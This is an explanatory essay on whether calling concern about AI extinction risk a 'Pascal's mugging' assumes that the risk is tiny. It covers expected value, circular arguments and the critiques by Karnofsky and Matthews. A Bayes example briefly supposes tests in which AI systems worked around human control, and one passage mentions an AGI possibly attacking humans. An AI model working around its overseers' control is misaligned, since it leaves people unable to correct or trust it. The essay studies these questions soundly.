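# Does calling AI risk a Pascal's mugging assume that the risk is tiny?

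## What a Pascal's mugging is, and how the charge is made against AI risk

A Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. A stranger asks for money and promises a payoff so large that, even multiplied by the tiny probability that the stranger will deliver it, it exceeds the amount requested. A person who goes strictly by the arithmetic hands over the money. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) introduced and named the case in *Pascal's Mugging*. He is also among the best-known people warning that artificial intelligence could kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) rewrote the thought experiment as a short dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*.

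Critics have since applied the name to concern about AI. They argue that worrying about an existential catastrophe caused by AI (human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential), or working to prevent one, repeats the mistake of paying the mugger.

### Expected value and Pascal's wager

Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a bicycle is worth $800 and thieves take one such bicycle in twenty each year. Going without insurance then has an expected cost of $40 a year, which is 5 percent of $800. By this measure, a theft policy at $30 a year is a good buy and one at $60 is a bad one, even though no owner ever loses exactly $40. Many sensible people would still buy the $60 policy, because losing $800 at once can hurt more than twenty times as much as losing $40. Decision theorists allow for this by using utilities instead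 of dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes utilities as numbers for the degree to which an agent values each outcome. An expected value maximiser always picks the act with the highest expected value.

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, applied this kind of reasoning to God. If there is no God, a believer loses something finite, such as some pleasures and some hours in church. If there is a God, the believer gains an eternity of happiness. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite loss can outweigh it, and the bettor doesn't have to decide how likely God is. The usual objection is that other gods are possible too, including one who rewards only atheists. Every way of living then has some chance of an infinite reward, so comparing expected rewards can't favor one over another. Yudkowsky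 thought this objection defeated the original wager, since infinities are "all the same size" and cancel. The mugging uses only finite numbers, which need not cancel.

### The mugger's arithmetic

In Yudkowsky's version, someone demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to run a computer program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for repeated exponentiation. One arrow gives an ordinary power, so 3^3 is 27. With two arrows, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. With three arrows, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion 3s tall. The number in the threat has four arrows and is far larger than that.

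An obvious defence is to believe the stranger less as the number goes up. Yudkowsky argues that this might fail under Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. It sets the prior of a hypothesis (the probability it gets before anyone weighs the evidence at hand) by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it, and each extra bit halves the prior. Magic powers from outside the universe need a long program, so the stranger's story starts with a minute prior. But a very short program can specify 3^^^^3, so raising the threat to that size lowers the prior far less than it raises the stake. Yudkowsky's example of a tiny probability is a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction still gives roughly 3^^^^3.

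In 2007, Yudkowsky was worried about how to design an AI. A person would dismiss the stranger, but a program that faithfully maximised expected value would have no way to do so, and the slightest imbalance between such possibilities would outweigh everything else in its decisions. Yudkowsky would not have paid either ("I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars"), but he could not satisfactorily explain why.

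In Bostrom's dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for double its contents tomorrow, or even ten times. Pascal declines, but allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger is honest. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal still declines, because the wallet holds 10 livres and he thinks the chance of this person turning up with 20,000 is far lower than 1 in 1,000. He is reasoning well so far, since he lowers the probability as the promised sum rises.

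Then the mugger claims magic powers and, before naming a reward, asks how likely it is that someone with those powers would deliver on any promise at all, however extravagant. Pascal puts the powers at one in a quadrillion, and the powers together with the delivery at one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal has also agreed that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, with no upper limit, and that the money in the wallet is worth one happy day, or 1 "Util". The rest is multiplication:

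- A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days has an expected value of 10^-16 × 10^16 = 1 Util. That is exactly what the wallet is worth, so the deal is fair.
- A promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days has an expected value of 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 Utils. Subtract the wallet and Pascal is 99 Utils ahead.

Pascal admits to seeing no flaw in the mathematics and pays.

The mugger can always raise the offer. If Pascal had said one in 10 quintillion, the mugger would have added three more zeros to the promise. Raising the offer stops working only if the victim's probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, so that a promise ten times bigger is at most a tenth as likely. Some people stipulate that it does. The entry *Pascal's mugging* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, describes a prior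 on which the chance of anyone being able to affect 10^n people is roughly 1 in 10^n. Under that prior, a larger n doesn't help the mugger. It is harder to say whether there is a good reason to adopt the prior, other than to avoid being mugged.

Pascal also has only the mugger's word, apart from a pale face and black clothes that the mugger points to as signs of an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension". Anybody can easily make such a claim, so a person who pays once can expect more people to try it. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Bram Cohen imagines a mugger who claims to be an alien, and argues that if people paid, the whole planet's productivity would collapse as its resources went to con artists. Cohen suggests professing great willingness to help any real alien and then asking for some evidence.

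### The charge and the stock reply

Critics argue that people who worry about AI ask for money, careers and laws because of a slim chance of an enormous loss. By the same reasoning, everyone should pay the mugger. Since nobody should, the critics conclude that we shouldn't accept such reasoning about AI either.

Cohen, a programmer best known for creating BitTorrent, explicitly compares AI risk to a Pascal's mugging. Others compare it to Pascal's original wager, as the writer Cory Doctorow did in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026) after sharing a stage with Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning. Bengio had insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it wildly irresponsible not to take precautions. To Doctorow, this sounded like "an AI-inflected version of Pascal's wager". In Doctorow's account, neither of them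 gave a probability. People often leave it out, which makes the charge hard to assess, because "it could happen, and it would be terrible" fits a one in 10 quadrillion chance and a one in three chance equally well. According to the Forum's entry, people misapply the term to anything with high stakes, whatever the probability.

The usual reply is to state a probability for the risk. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes this remark to criticise it. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) gives "about a 50% chance we all die". Ten percent is a quadrillion times the probability that Bostrom's Pascal assigned to the mugger keeping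 his promise.

The blog Thing of Things makes the reply at more length in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. The blogger had been asking people who work in AI safety how likely human extinction is in the next decade, and heard 10, 20, 50 and occasionally 99 percent. Nobody said one in a sextillion and then appealed to the septillions of people who might live in the future. The blogger doesn't believe the 10 percent figure and would guess about 1 percent if pressed, but thinks the reply holds at 1 percent too, since people reason about chances of that size all the time. Someone who remembers that the library gives out free ice cream one day a week, but not which day, can drop by to check without falling for a philosophical trick. Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, extends the argument to much smaller chances. People routinely insure against or try to prevent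 one-in-a-million risks, so he argues that risks at least that likely should not raise the worry about Pascal's mugging.

Critics can reply that the 10 percent figure has no evidence behind it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk likewise objects that no data support the figure. This objection only partly supports the mugging charge, because the charge requires the probability to be minute, and if nobody knows the probability, nobody knows that it is minute. But on one reading, Pascal's mistake was to accept a stranger's unsupported word as evidence. A critic who thinks the experts' percentages are no better supported can make the same complaint whether the figure is 10 percent or one in 10 quadrillion, and replying that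 10 percent is large does not answer it.

### Which probability?

The dispute involves at least three probabilities, which the exchange so far treats as one. People on both sides switch between them.

The baseline probability is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe if nobody does anything more to prevent it. People in the field call it "p(doom)", though they use that term loosely. The figures from Hubinger and Irving are closest to this probability. The difference-making probability is the probability that a given action averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. It cannot be higher than the baseline, since there must be a catastrophe to avert, and it can be far lower.

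Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, gives a case where a disaster is likely but one person has almost no chance of preventing it. God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for a wallet. This looks like a mugging, but the stranger denies it because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50 percent. The figure is correct, but nobody should hand over the wallet, because the chance that doing so changes the result is still next to nothing. So a high p(doom) does not on its own answer the charge, at least when the question is what one person should do. A reader who works in AI safety made a similar point in a comment under the Thing of Things post, saying that the best version of the charge is about how little a typical person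 can change the risk. Thornley says the charge fails anyway, because one person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough.

Cohen may also be making this version of the charge, against a form of "AI doomsaying" on which AI will *inevitably* bring about armageddon. People who hold that position are not relying on a tiny baseline risk.

The remaining number is the probability that the future is as large as claimed. Some arguments for reducing existential risk count everyone who might ever live if humanity survives, and the totals get very big. Lewis gives the example of a 10^-20 chance of winning a prize worth 10^40. This gamble has the same expected value as a guaranteed 10^20, but Lewis finds it counterintuitive to treat the two as equal when making a decision. In arguments about existential risk, the figure of 10^40 is itself a guess about space settlement, digital minds and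 much else, and it could be wrong.

A rough formula shows how the pieces fit together:

expected lives saved = d × (N + q × F)

Here d is the difference-making probability, N is the number of people alive now, and q is the probability that a humanity which avoids the catastrophe goes on to have F further people. The baseline matters only because d cannot exceed it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) in effect uses this formula without the future people. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, which is 0.001 times the little over eight billion people now alive. With the mugger's probability of one in 10 quadrillion instead of 0.001, the expected number is less than a millionth of one life. At probabilities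 that small, the people now alive add almost nothing to the expected value, so the argument works only if F is astronomically large.

A fairly good test of whether an argument about AI resembles the mugging is whether it still holds without F. Gowers's does if 0.1 is anywhere near right, but Gowers offers that figure only as an "if". The figure is also for mathematicians as a group. If it is divided equally among a thousand of them, each has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, which is right at Lewis's threshold.

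### Two ways to reject the conclusion

The philosopher Richard Y Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, complains that when other philosophers dismiss AI risk, it is usually unclear what they are denying. They may be confident that the risk is negligible, or they may think people should ignore it even though it is not negligible. A critic who calls AI risk a Pascal's mugging could mean either, and each view has a different difficulty.

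A critic who means that the risk is negligible may be begging the question by using a premise that the other party would accept only if they already accepted the conclusion. Someone who puts the baseline risk at 10 percent will not agree that the case for concern rests on a tiny probability, and calling the case a mugging gives them no new reason to agree.

A critic who means that people should ignore the risk regardless may be making a Moorean shift, which means rejecting an argument's premises because you are more certain that its conclusion is false than that its premises are true. The name comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who was more certain that he had two hands than of any premise a sceptic could use to prove otherwise. Yudkowsky's refusal to give the mugger five dollars is a respectable Moorean shift, since almost everyone is more certain that the mugger shouldn't be paid than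 that expected value is the right rule for every choice. It is much less clear that almost everyone is that certain AI risk deserves no attention.

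## Whether the charge assumes what it sets out to show

Some uses of the charge beg the question and others don't, and writing out the steps makes it easier to tell them apart. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) did this for three other popular objections to worrying about AI. One was the Distraction Argument, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI does now. One of its premises was that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. They found no evidence for this and thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the investment. They also remarked that scholars have hardly examined scepticism about AI risk, even though it is widespread in newspapers and on social media.

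The mugging charge is not one of their three. In the same style, it goes roughly like this:

1. The baseline probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is tiny.
2. The case for acting on AI risk relies on the size of the stake to make up for that tiny probability.
3. A vast stake cannot make up for a tiny probability. Otherwise everyone should pay the mugger.
4. So the case for acting on AI risk fails.

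The conclusion follows from the premises and doesn't just repeat one of them. Premise 1 introduces the tiny probability, and premise 2 depends on it. Someone who puts the baseline at 10 percent will deny both, because they don't think there is a tiny probability for the stake to make up for. Some people also reject premise 3. In *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager*, for example, the blogger who writes Bentham's Bulldog says that people draw the wrong lesson from Pascal when they decide they can ignore low probabilities. But most of the dispute about AI is over premise 1.

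Whether a risk is "tiny" depends on the period it covers. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the mugging gives the example of a 1 in 100 risk per century, which is the same as 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. A critic could make almost any danger look negligible by choosing a short enough period, so the two sides should agree on a period before they argue about the number. They don't need to agree on exactly where "tiny" begins. Lewis draws the line at about 1 in a million and Bentham's Bulldog at about 1 in 10,000, and a 10 percent chance within a decade is far above both.

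### The label as a reason to think the risk is tiny

A critic might use the charge to support premise 1 itself. The critic would then argue that worrying about AI is a Pascal's mugging, that the probability in a Pascal's mugging is tiny, and that the probability of an AI catastrophe is therefore tiny.

The charge begs the question. McKeon (2015), in *Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question*, defines a kind of circularity that depends on whom the argument is for. An argument is circular for a particular person if the things they would have to accept, directly or indirectly, in order to accept the conclusion include the conclusion itself. Suppose someone with no opinion about AI wants to check whether worrying about it is a mugging. They need to find a vast stake and a tiny probability. Human extinction is a vast stake by anyone's standards. But to confirm that the probability is tiny,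 they would have to settle the same question that the argument was supposed to settle for them.

A critic could reply that muggings work on people who *overestimate* the probability. A comment in the thread *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS* makes this point about finite versions of the wager, which tempt people only if they assign a high enough probability. The comment gives 1 in 2,000 as an example of a "silly high" figure. On this view, proponents can't rebut the charge by saying they put the risk at 10 percent, because a victim would also give a high figure.

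That is a fair point about victims, but it changes the accusation. Bostrom's Pascal believes that the mugger will almost certainly not deliver, and pays anyway. If he makes a mistake, it is in how he acts on a tiny probability. A person who wrongly believes that the chance is 10 percent is mistaken about the world, but it is sensible for them to act on that belief. A critic who calls proponents victims of this second sort still has to show that 10 percent is much too high.

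### From huge stakes to a tiny probability

Few people would state the circular argument so openly. It is easier to make by association, when somebody mentions an enormous payoff and the listener thinks of Pascal and so assumes that the probability is tiny. Yudkowsky (2009) named this mistake in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, prompted by a conversation at lunch. He had said that physics might allow an infinite future, and that if it did, losing that future would outweigh every finite mistake. Somebody asked whether that wasn't a form of Pascal's wager.

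Yudkowsky's main example is cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. An advocate says that it could give a person a thousand more years of life, and a sceptic hears Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky reconstructs the sceptic's reasoning in four steps:

1. Cryonics has a large payoff.
2. Therefore, the argument for it would work even if the probability were tiny.
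3. Therefore, the probability is tiny.
4. Therefore, it isn't worth thinking about.

The third step doesn't follow from the second. Suppose an insurer offers to cover an $800 bicycle for $1 a year. The policy would be a good buy even if thieves took only one bicycle in 500 a year, since the expected loss would be $1.60. The owner can't infer from this how many bicycles thieves actually take, which may well be one in twenty.

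According to Yudkowsky, Pascal's original wager fails because the probability is minute and because equally minute possibilities, such as a god who punishes Christians, point the other way, not because the reward is large. People who react only to the size of the reward haven't checked for either problem. They also tend to assume that the payoff is the only reason to take the scenario seriously, whereas Yudkowsky thinks cryonics would deserve a significant probability even if nobody mentioned the payoff. Many people disagree with him about cryonics, but that doesn't make the four-step argument any better.

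Bentham's Bulldog describes the same thing happening with insects. The blogger had argued on the forum LessWrong that even a 10 percent chance that insects feel intense pain makes their pain enormously important, because there are about 10^18 of them. Ten percent of that number is more than ten million insects for every living person. Many readers called the argument a Pascal's mugging, though 10 percent is higher than the risk of being shot in one round of Russian roulette with an eleven-chambered gun. The blogger suspects that people use the label when a conclusion would require them to change how they live, and has never heard anyone apply it to the worry that the war in Ukraine could turn nuclear.

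A sceptic who asks "isn't that Pascal's wager?" may just be asking for the missing parts of the argument, as a commenter under Yudkowsky's post pointed out. The cryonics advocate in the example has named a huge payoff but given no probability, no account of what might go wrong and no argument that a thousand years is worth much more than fifty. It is a good question to put to anybody who argues from the stakes alone, and the advocate can answer it by giving a probability and reasons for it.

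A bigger claim does sometimes deserve less belief, as Bostrom's Pascal saw when the mugger first raised his offer. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* discusses a more general version of this idea from Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky suggests that life experience could give a person a prior for how much good their actions do, for instance a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. On that curve, the chance that an action does at least six units of good is about one in a billion, and the chance of doing more falls very quickly. The mugger's offer is much further out, so Karnofsky can turn it down using a prior that wasn't invented for that purpose.

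The discussion of Karnofsky's idea raises the worry that ordinary decisions are a poor guide to something so unlike them. A further problem for AI is that the curve describes how much good a person's *actions* do. It might give somebody a reason to doubt that their donation will save the world, but it gives them much less reason to doubt that the world is in danger. The fact that most people have never done anything very important doesn't make an asteroid on course for Earth any less likely to hit.

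### Two readers of the same evidence

Suppose that a critic starts with a prior of 1 in a billion that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and a proponent starts with 1 percent. Both then read about a series of tests in which AI systems worked around human control. They agree that these results are 100 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as they are if it isn't. (Real critics and proponents often disagree about this too, but it helps to leave that aside.)

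Bayes' rule tells each of them how far to move. It is simplest with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The proponent and the critic agree on a likelihood ratio of 100. The proponent's odds start at 1 to 99 and become 100 to 99, a probability of just over 50 percent. The critic's odds start at 1 to 999,999,999 and become roughly 1 to 10 million.

Next, somebody tells both readers that worrying about AI is a Pascal's mugging. The speaker bases this on the size of the stake and on an opinion both readers already knew about. The speaker would have said the same thing whether or not a catastrophe was coming, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and each reader's odds of a catastrophe stay the same.

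| | Critic | Proponent |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 |
| After reading the test results (ratio of 100) | about 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 2 |
| After hearing "that's a Pascal's mugging" (ratio of 1) | about 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 2 |

The critic's probability of 1 in 10 million is below Lewis's line of 1 in a million, so the critic can still consistently call the case for concern a mugging. The proponent, at 50 percent, can consistently reject the label. Whether each of them applies the label depends on the probability they already hold, so the label can't help them agree on a probability.

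The charge could lower the proponent's estimate in one way, as evidence of an informed person's opinion, if the proponent respects the speaker's judgment and didn't already know the speaker's view. If such a person is half as likely to make the charge when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't, the proponent's odds of catastrophe fall from 100:99 to 50:99, or from about 50 percent to about 34 percent. But the speaker would have had the same effect by saying "I think the chance is about one in ten million", and the proponent could then have asked why.

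Both the critic and the proponent in this example respond to evidence, so the critic isn't being dogmatic. Four independent findings as strong as the first would multiply the critic's odds by 100 million and raise the probability from one in a billion to about 9 percent. If the tests had instead been equally reassuring, the proponent's estimate would have dropped from 1 percent to about 1 in 10,000. Their estimates are far apart because their starting points were, so a critic who wants to win the argument needs to explain why one in a billion was a reasonable place to start.

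### When the critic has other grounds

Some critics first argue that an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely, perhaps because they think machines will never be capable enough, and then add that anyone who still wants to act must be relying on the size of the stakes. This isn't circular, because they have argued separately that the risk is tiny.

The critic's reasons for thinking the risk is tiny have to establish that on their own, because calling the concern a Pascal's mugging adds no support. AISafety.info's *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* makes this point in a footnote. If there is a good reason, X, to think that an existential catastrophe from AI is extremely improbable, then perhaps only a Pascalian argument could justify caring about it. But the people who do care mostly say that disaster is plausible, so they will want to hear about X, and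 the footnote recommends that critics discuss X instead of Pascal.

Before Doctorow compares Yoshua Bengio's argument to Pascal's wager, he tells readers of Pluralistic that he doesn't think AI is intelligent, or that the current statistical techniques will lead to intelligence. Readers who agree with him already have a reason to be less afraid of superhuman AI, and readers who disagree will think that Bengio is worried about something real, so the comparison makes little difference to either group.

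X also has to be a reason to think the probability is *low*, and a lack of reasons to think it is high isn't enough. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, a reply to the journalist Dylan Matthews, warns against mistaking deep uncertainty for deep scepticism and says that guesses about uncertain claims should be closer to 50 percent. This doesn't work as a general rule, because a catastrophe may require several uncertain things to happen together. Five independent steps with a 50 percent chance each have a joint probability of about 3 percent. But it takes thirty such steps to reach one in a billion, and a critic needs to know quite a lot about AI to arrive at a probability that low.

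### When the opponent supplies the tiny probability

The charge works much better against people who say that the probability doesn't matter. Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, describes an argument that the long-term future is so vast that "we can basically ignore the probability", provided it isn't too absurdly small. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* asks how probable the destruction of humanity must be to outweigh the benefits of whatever might cause it. Someone who answers "any probability above zero" is making the same kind of argument.

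The critic can then argue that the proponent ought to hand over the wallet. The proponent says that a large enough stake justifies acting on any probability, however small. The mugger's promise has some probability above zero, and the mugger can make the stake as large as he likes. If the proponent still refuses, the critic can conclude that the proponent doesn't accept the principle and should stop using it to argue about AI.

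This argument isn't circular. The critic hasn't claimed that the risk is tiny, since it was the proponent who offered to argue as if it were. The proponent can still answer the charge by accepting that one should pay the mugger, which a few philosophers come close to recommending, or by finding a relevant difference between the mugger and AI.

Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes such a difference harder to find. In Balfour's dialogue, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal, who maximises expected value, for a pint. The stranger has no magic powers and relies on research into existential risk, arguing that humanity's future could be enormous and that everyday actions have some infinitesimal chance of affecting it. Balfour considers this mugging more insidious than Bostrom's because the facts about the future are plausible and the probabilities are realistic. Pascal's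 descendant can no longer refuse just because the stranger is obviously making it all up.

This reply defeats the claim that a tiny probability would be enough, but it leaves open whether the probability is tiny. A proponent who says "I think it's 10 percent, and even one in a sextillion would be enough" has made two arguments, and the reply defeats only the second. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* calls people who argue from a one in a sextillion chance "very silly", and says the same of those who dismiss all work on existential risk because that argument fails.

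A reader who replied to the same post on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks the blogger has misunderstood which probability the critics mean. In this reader's view, the tiny number is the chance that the future will contain septillions of people, and a high risk of extinction makes that number smaller. For example, if humanity faced a 10 percent risk of extinction every century, its chance of lasting another 10,000 years would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The effect is much weaker if the danger is concentrated in one century and then passes. But the reader is right that a 10 percent p(doom) doesn't answer someone who objects to multiplying by septillions. The reader also agrees that a 10 percent risk of extinction deserves a lot of attention for the sake of the next few generations alone.

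### The critic's best defence

A critic could object that the accusation of circularity is too easy to make. A valid argument's premises guarantee its conclusion, so anyone sure that the conclusion is false has to reject a premise. To that person, the argument will always seem to assume the point at issue. Arguments for AI risk are open to the same accusation. The philosopher John Hawthorne and his coauthors analyse one with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Somebody certain that humanity will survive could accuse anyone using this argument of begging the question.

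The critic can then fall back on a Moorean shift. Sampson defends this move in *Moorean Arguments Against the Error Theory*, as part of a dispute over whether any moral claims are true, and illustrates it with an argument from the ancient philosopher Zeno. Zeno argued that nothing moves, because anything that moves must cross infinitely many stretches of space and so complete infinitely many tasks, which nothing can do. Most people can't say which premise is wrong, but they can see that cars move, so they reasonably conclude that one of the premises is false.

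Zeno might complain that "cars move" begs the question. Sampson replies that the Moorean is inviting Zeno to compare how plausible the two sets of premises are. Every argument has to start somewhere, and "cars move" is a better place to start than an abstract claim about infinite tasks. A critic of AI risk could likewise say that humanity's survival is more believable than Hawthorne's two premises taken together. The critic may be right to reject the conclusion without knowing which premise is false.

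But the comparison with Zeno also shows that the critic needs grounds for disbelief. Sampson insists that the force of a Moorean argument depends on how much confidence its premise deserves, not on how confident anyone feels. People who reject Zeno's conclusion have watched things move all their lives, but nobody has watched humanity survive the arrival of machines more capable than people. So the critic's disbelief has to rest on something else, such as a record of failed predictions of doom or a reason to think that no such machine could kill everyone. The label "Pascal's mugging", the size of the stake and the inconvenience of the conclusion can't justify that disbelief.

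The mugging charge also requires the critic to be nearly certain that humanity will survive AI. A critic who is only 90 percent sure can reject the two-premise argument as a proof that AI will destroy humanity, but still accepts a 10 percent risk, as many proponents do. To get from Hawthorne's premises to a risk of one in a billion, the critic could give each premise a chance of about 1 in 32,000. If the critic instead gives AI an even chance of becoming extremely powerful, then the chance that such an AI would destroy humanity can be no more than 1 in 500 million. Common sense may support the belief that we will probably be fine, but it is hard to believe that it supports odds of a billion to one.

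Some critics may be surer about what people should do than about the size of the risk. They may find it absurd that anyone should give up a career or slow down a useful technology because of AI, and conclude that the argument for doing so must be flawed. That is a legitimate Moorean shift if the recommendation really is absurd, but it doesn't show which premise is false. The risk may be tiny, the proposed action may not reduce a substantial risk, or expected value may be the wrong rule for such choices. A critic who infers that the risk is tiny because the recommendation is absurd has to rule out the other explanations first.

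Opponents can also try to explain away the critic's disbelief. Sampson reports that philosophers who deny moral truths have suggested that people trust their moral convictions because these are familiar and comforting. Opponents could say this at least as easily about the conviction that humanity will survive. Rob Wiblin, whom the response to Matthews quotes, thinks that people who throw out calculations about existential risk mostly want to avoid a weird conclusion. Critics can explain away the worry about AI in a similar way. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* observes that people who look into AI and conclude that it will kill everyone take jobs in AI safety, while those who conclude that it will merely automate software engineering do something else. A survey of AI safety workers will therefore find many worried people whatever the truth is. These explanations don't show what the probability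 is, but each is a reason to give less weight to somebody's hunch.

Even a justified Moorean shift may not persuade anyone else. McPherson's *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* describes a disagreement among philosophers about what Moore's argument achieves. Some think it succeeds at "offense", by giving sceptics a reason to abandon their view. Others think it succeeds only at "defense", meaning that Moore may go on believing in the external world but the sceptic has no new reason to join him. Similarly, a critic with good independent grounds for thinking that AI is safe is entitled to stay unmoved by an argument for AI risk, even one the critic can't yet refute. But if the critic calls the argument a Pascal's mugging without stating those grounds, the critic gives its proponent no reason to abandon it.

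## What critics who make the charge have argued

### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky made the charge against a charity, the Singularity Institute, though he agreed with it that AI was dangerous. The Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to ensure that machines far more intelligent than people would be "Friendly", with goals that fit what humans want. Its supporters repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate it. On GiveWell's blog (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. He still didn't think giving to the Institute was a strong opportunity to do good.

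Karnofsky (2011) then interviewed the Institute's staff. He told them he accepted that unfriendly AI was an existential risk but doubted they had the right team or approach. Other people had told him that this didn't matter, since the project was worth funding even at an infinitesimal probability of success. He called that argument a Pascal's mugging, and the staff agreed: "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't."

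The tiny probability here is the chance that the Institute succeeds, and it came from the Institute's own supporters. A high baseline probability of disaster therefore doesn't resolve Karnofsky's complaint. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who donated to the Institute, tried that reply in an exchange with Karnofsky the same year (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. Karnofsky's worry, which is compatible with Tallinn's estimate, was that working on the problem so early was like designing Facebook before anyone had built the internet.

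In a long post on LessWrong in 2012, Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. He had three main objections to its plan:

- Suppose the Institute built an AGI that it believed to be Friendly, and 100 of the world's most qualified people checked the reasoning. Karnofsky put the chance that switching it on would still end in disaster at over 90 percent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.
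- The Institute assumed that an AGI would be an agent that acts on its own goals. Karnofsky thought it could be a tool, like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user.
- The Institute's scenario required many specific things to happen. He put the chance that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant at over 90 percent.

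These figures make the Institute's chance of success small but not infinitesimal. If the two 90 percent figures are independent, they leave a chance of just under 1 percent at most, and the Institute would also have had to be the group whose work mattered. Karnofsky gave no overall figure, but he had doubts about the organisation's competence, partly because it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

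Karnofsky also listed some doubts about the danger itself. AGI might be far away, it might be less powerful than the Institute expected, and it might prefer negotiating with humans to attacking them. He wrote that he would have found the Institute's case strong if those had been his only objections, so he probably did not think the baseline probability was tiny.

He even thought that the Institute's work might raise the risk, by encouraging people to build agents instead of tools. This is a serious problem for anyone who argues from how much is at stake, because if a donation is more likely to cause a catastrophe than to avert one, a bigger future makes the donation worse.

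Karnofsky had a general reason for distrusting very large estimates as well, which *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* summarises before criticising it. He treated an estimate of a charity's value as a noisy measurement and combined it with his bell-curve prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1). If the error in the estimate also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of s, the best guess at the true value is:

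adjusted value = estimate ÷ (1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to 5. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.001, so the larger estimate ends up much lower. This result depends heavily on assuming a bell curve, under which extremely good charities are almost impossible. If a few charities are thousands of times better than the rest, a prior that allowed for them would shrink the large estimate less.

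Karnofsky replied to that post in 2013 that he had never meant to rule out charities that work on existential risk. He thought the possibility of a vast gain neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it is a good one. He would support an existential risk charity that made a strong case that it was likely to have an impact, not just that even a tiny chance of success has a high expected value. In 2012 he had already called reducing such risks a relatively high-potential cause, and had suggested that donors who cared about it set money aside until a better organisation came along.

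Karnofsky also explained what his prior was about. Suppose one action has a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving 10^30 lives and another has a 50 percent chance of saving one life. On paper, the first saves an expected 10^20 lives and the second saves half a life. Karnofsky thought people who make this comparison often forget that a person who is saved may go on to help others, with a small chance of an enormous effect. Counting that possibility adds huge numbers to the second action too, so the gap may be much smaller than it looks.

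### Matthews at the conference

Dylan Matthews attended Effective Altruism Global, a 2015 conference at a Google campus in Mountain View, and wrote about it for Vox. The article's opening appears in NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). When he questioned the focus on AI, a common response from supporters was that "a very, very, very small likelihood of us decreasing AI risk" still trumped global poverty, because 10^52 people might live in the future. Ball (2021) reproduces the passage in *My expected value is bigger than yours*.

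Matthews replied by imagining a wizard who says that humans are about to go extinct unless somebody pays $10 for a magical spell. Even if the chance that the wizard is telling the truth is about one in 10 quintillion, paying the $10 saves more than 10^32 lives in expectation. He called this a Pascal's mugging, and a huge problem for anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction "to the exclusion of anything else".

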